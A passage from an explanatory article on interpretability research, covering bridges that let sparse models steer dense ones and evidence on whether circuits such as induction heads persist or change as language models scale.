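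Gao and colleagues then linked a sparse model more directly to a four-layer dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two before each attention and MLP layer. They gave the models text with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal to represent a single quotation mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

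These experiments show that researchers can use a concept identified in the sparse model to steer the dense one. But the dense model was tiny, and because the researchers had trained this sparse model to match its activity, the result doesn't show that the two would develop the same circuit independently.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to explain a leading model in full. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and using the circuits found in them as a guide to what to look for in larger models. This would work only if the same patterns recur at every scale, which the researchers consider plausible but have not shown.

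### Which mechanisms depend on a model's ability?

The best evidence of mechanisms persisting in larger models is for simple operations that many tasks need, such as copying an earlier word, moving to the next item in a list or suppressing a repeated name. Researchers have found induction heads in models of every size they have examined with more than one layer, and GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for indirect object identification (IOI) and for naming colours.

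A mechanism can persist in larger models but become less important, as induction heads do for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt see this as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different networks develop the same features and circuits. Someone who studied only the smallest Pythia model would have found a real mechanism but misjudged its role in the larger ones.

Other mechanisms appear or strengthen as models become more capable. Only the largest Chinchilla model could match multiple-choice answers to their letters, and Haiku shares more features between languages than 18L does. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, larger models were more reliable at planning ahead to choose "an" before "accountant". But the number of parameters is a poor guide to when such a mechanism will appear, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama model also succeeds at multiple choice.

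Researchers know least about tasks that require several steps or long answers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) excluded such tasks and studied models with at most 4 billion parameters. In those models, circuits that stayed consistent across examples of a task tended to be less distinct from circuits for other tasks. Larger models may have enough capacity for each task to have a circuit that is both consistent and distinct, but the study could not test this.
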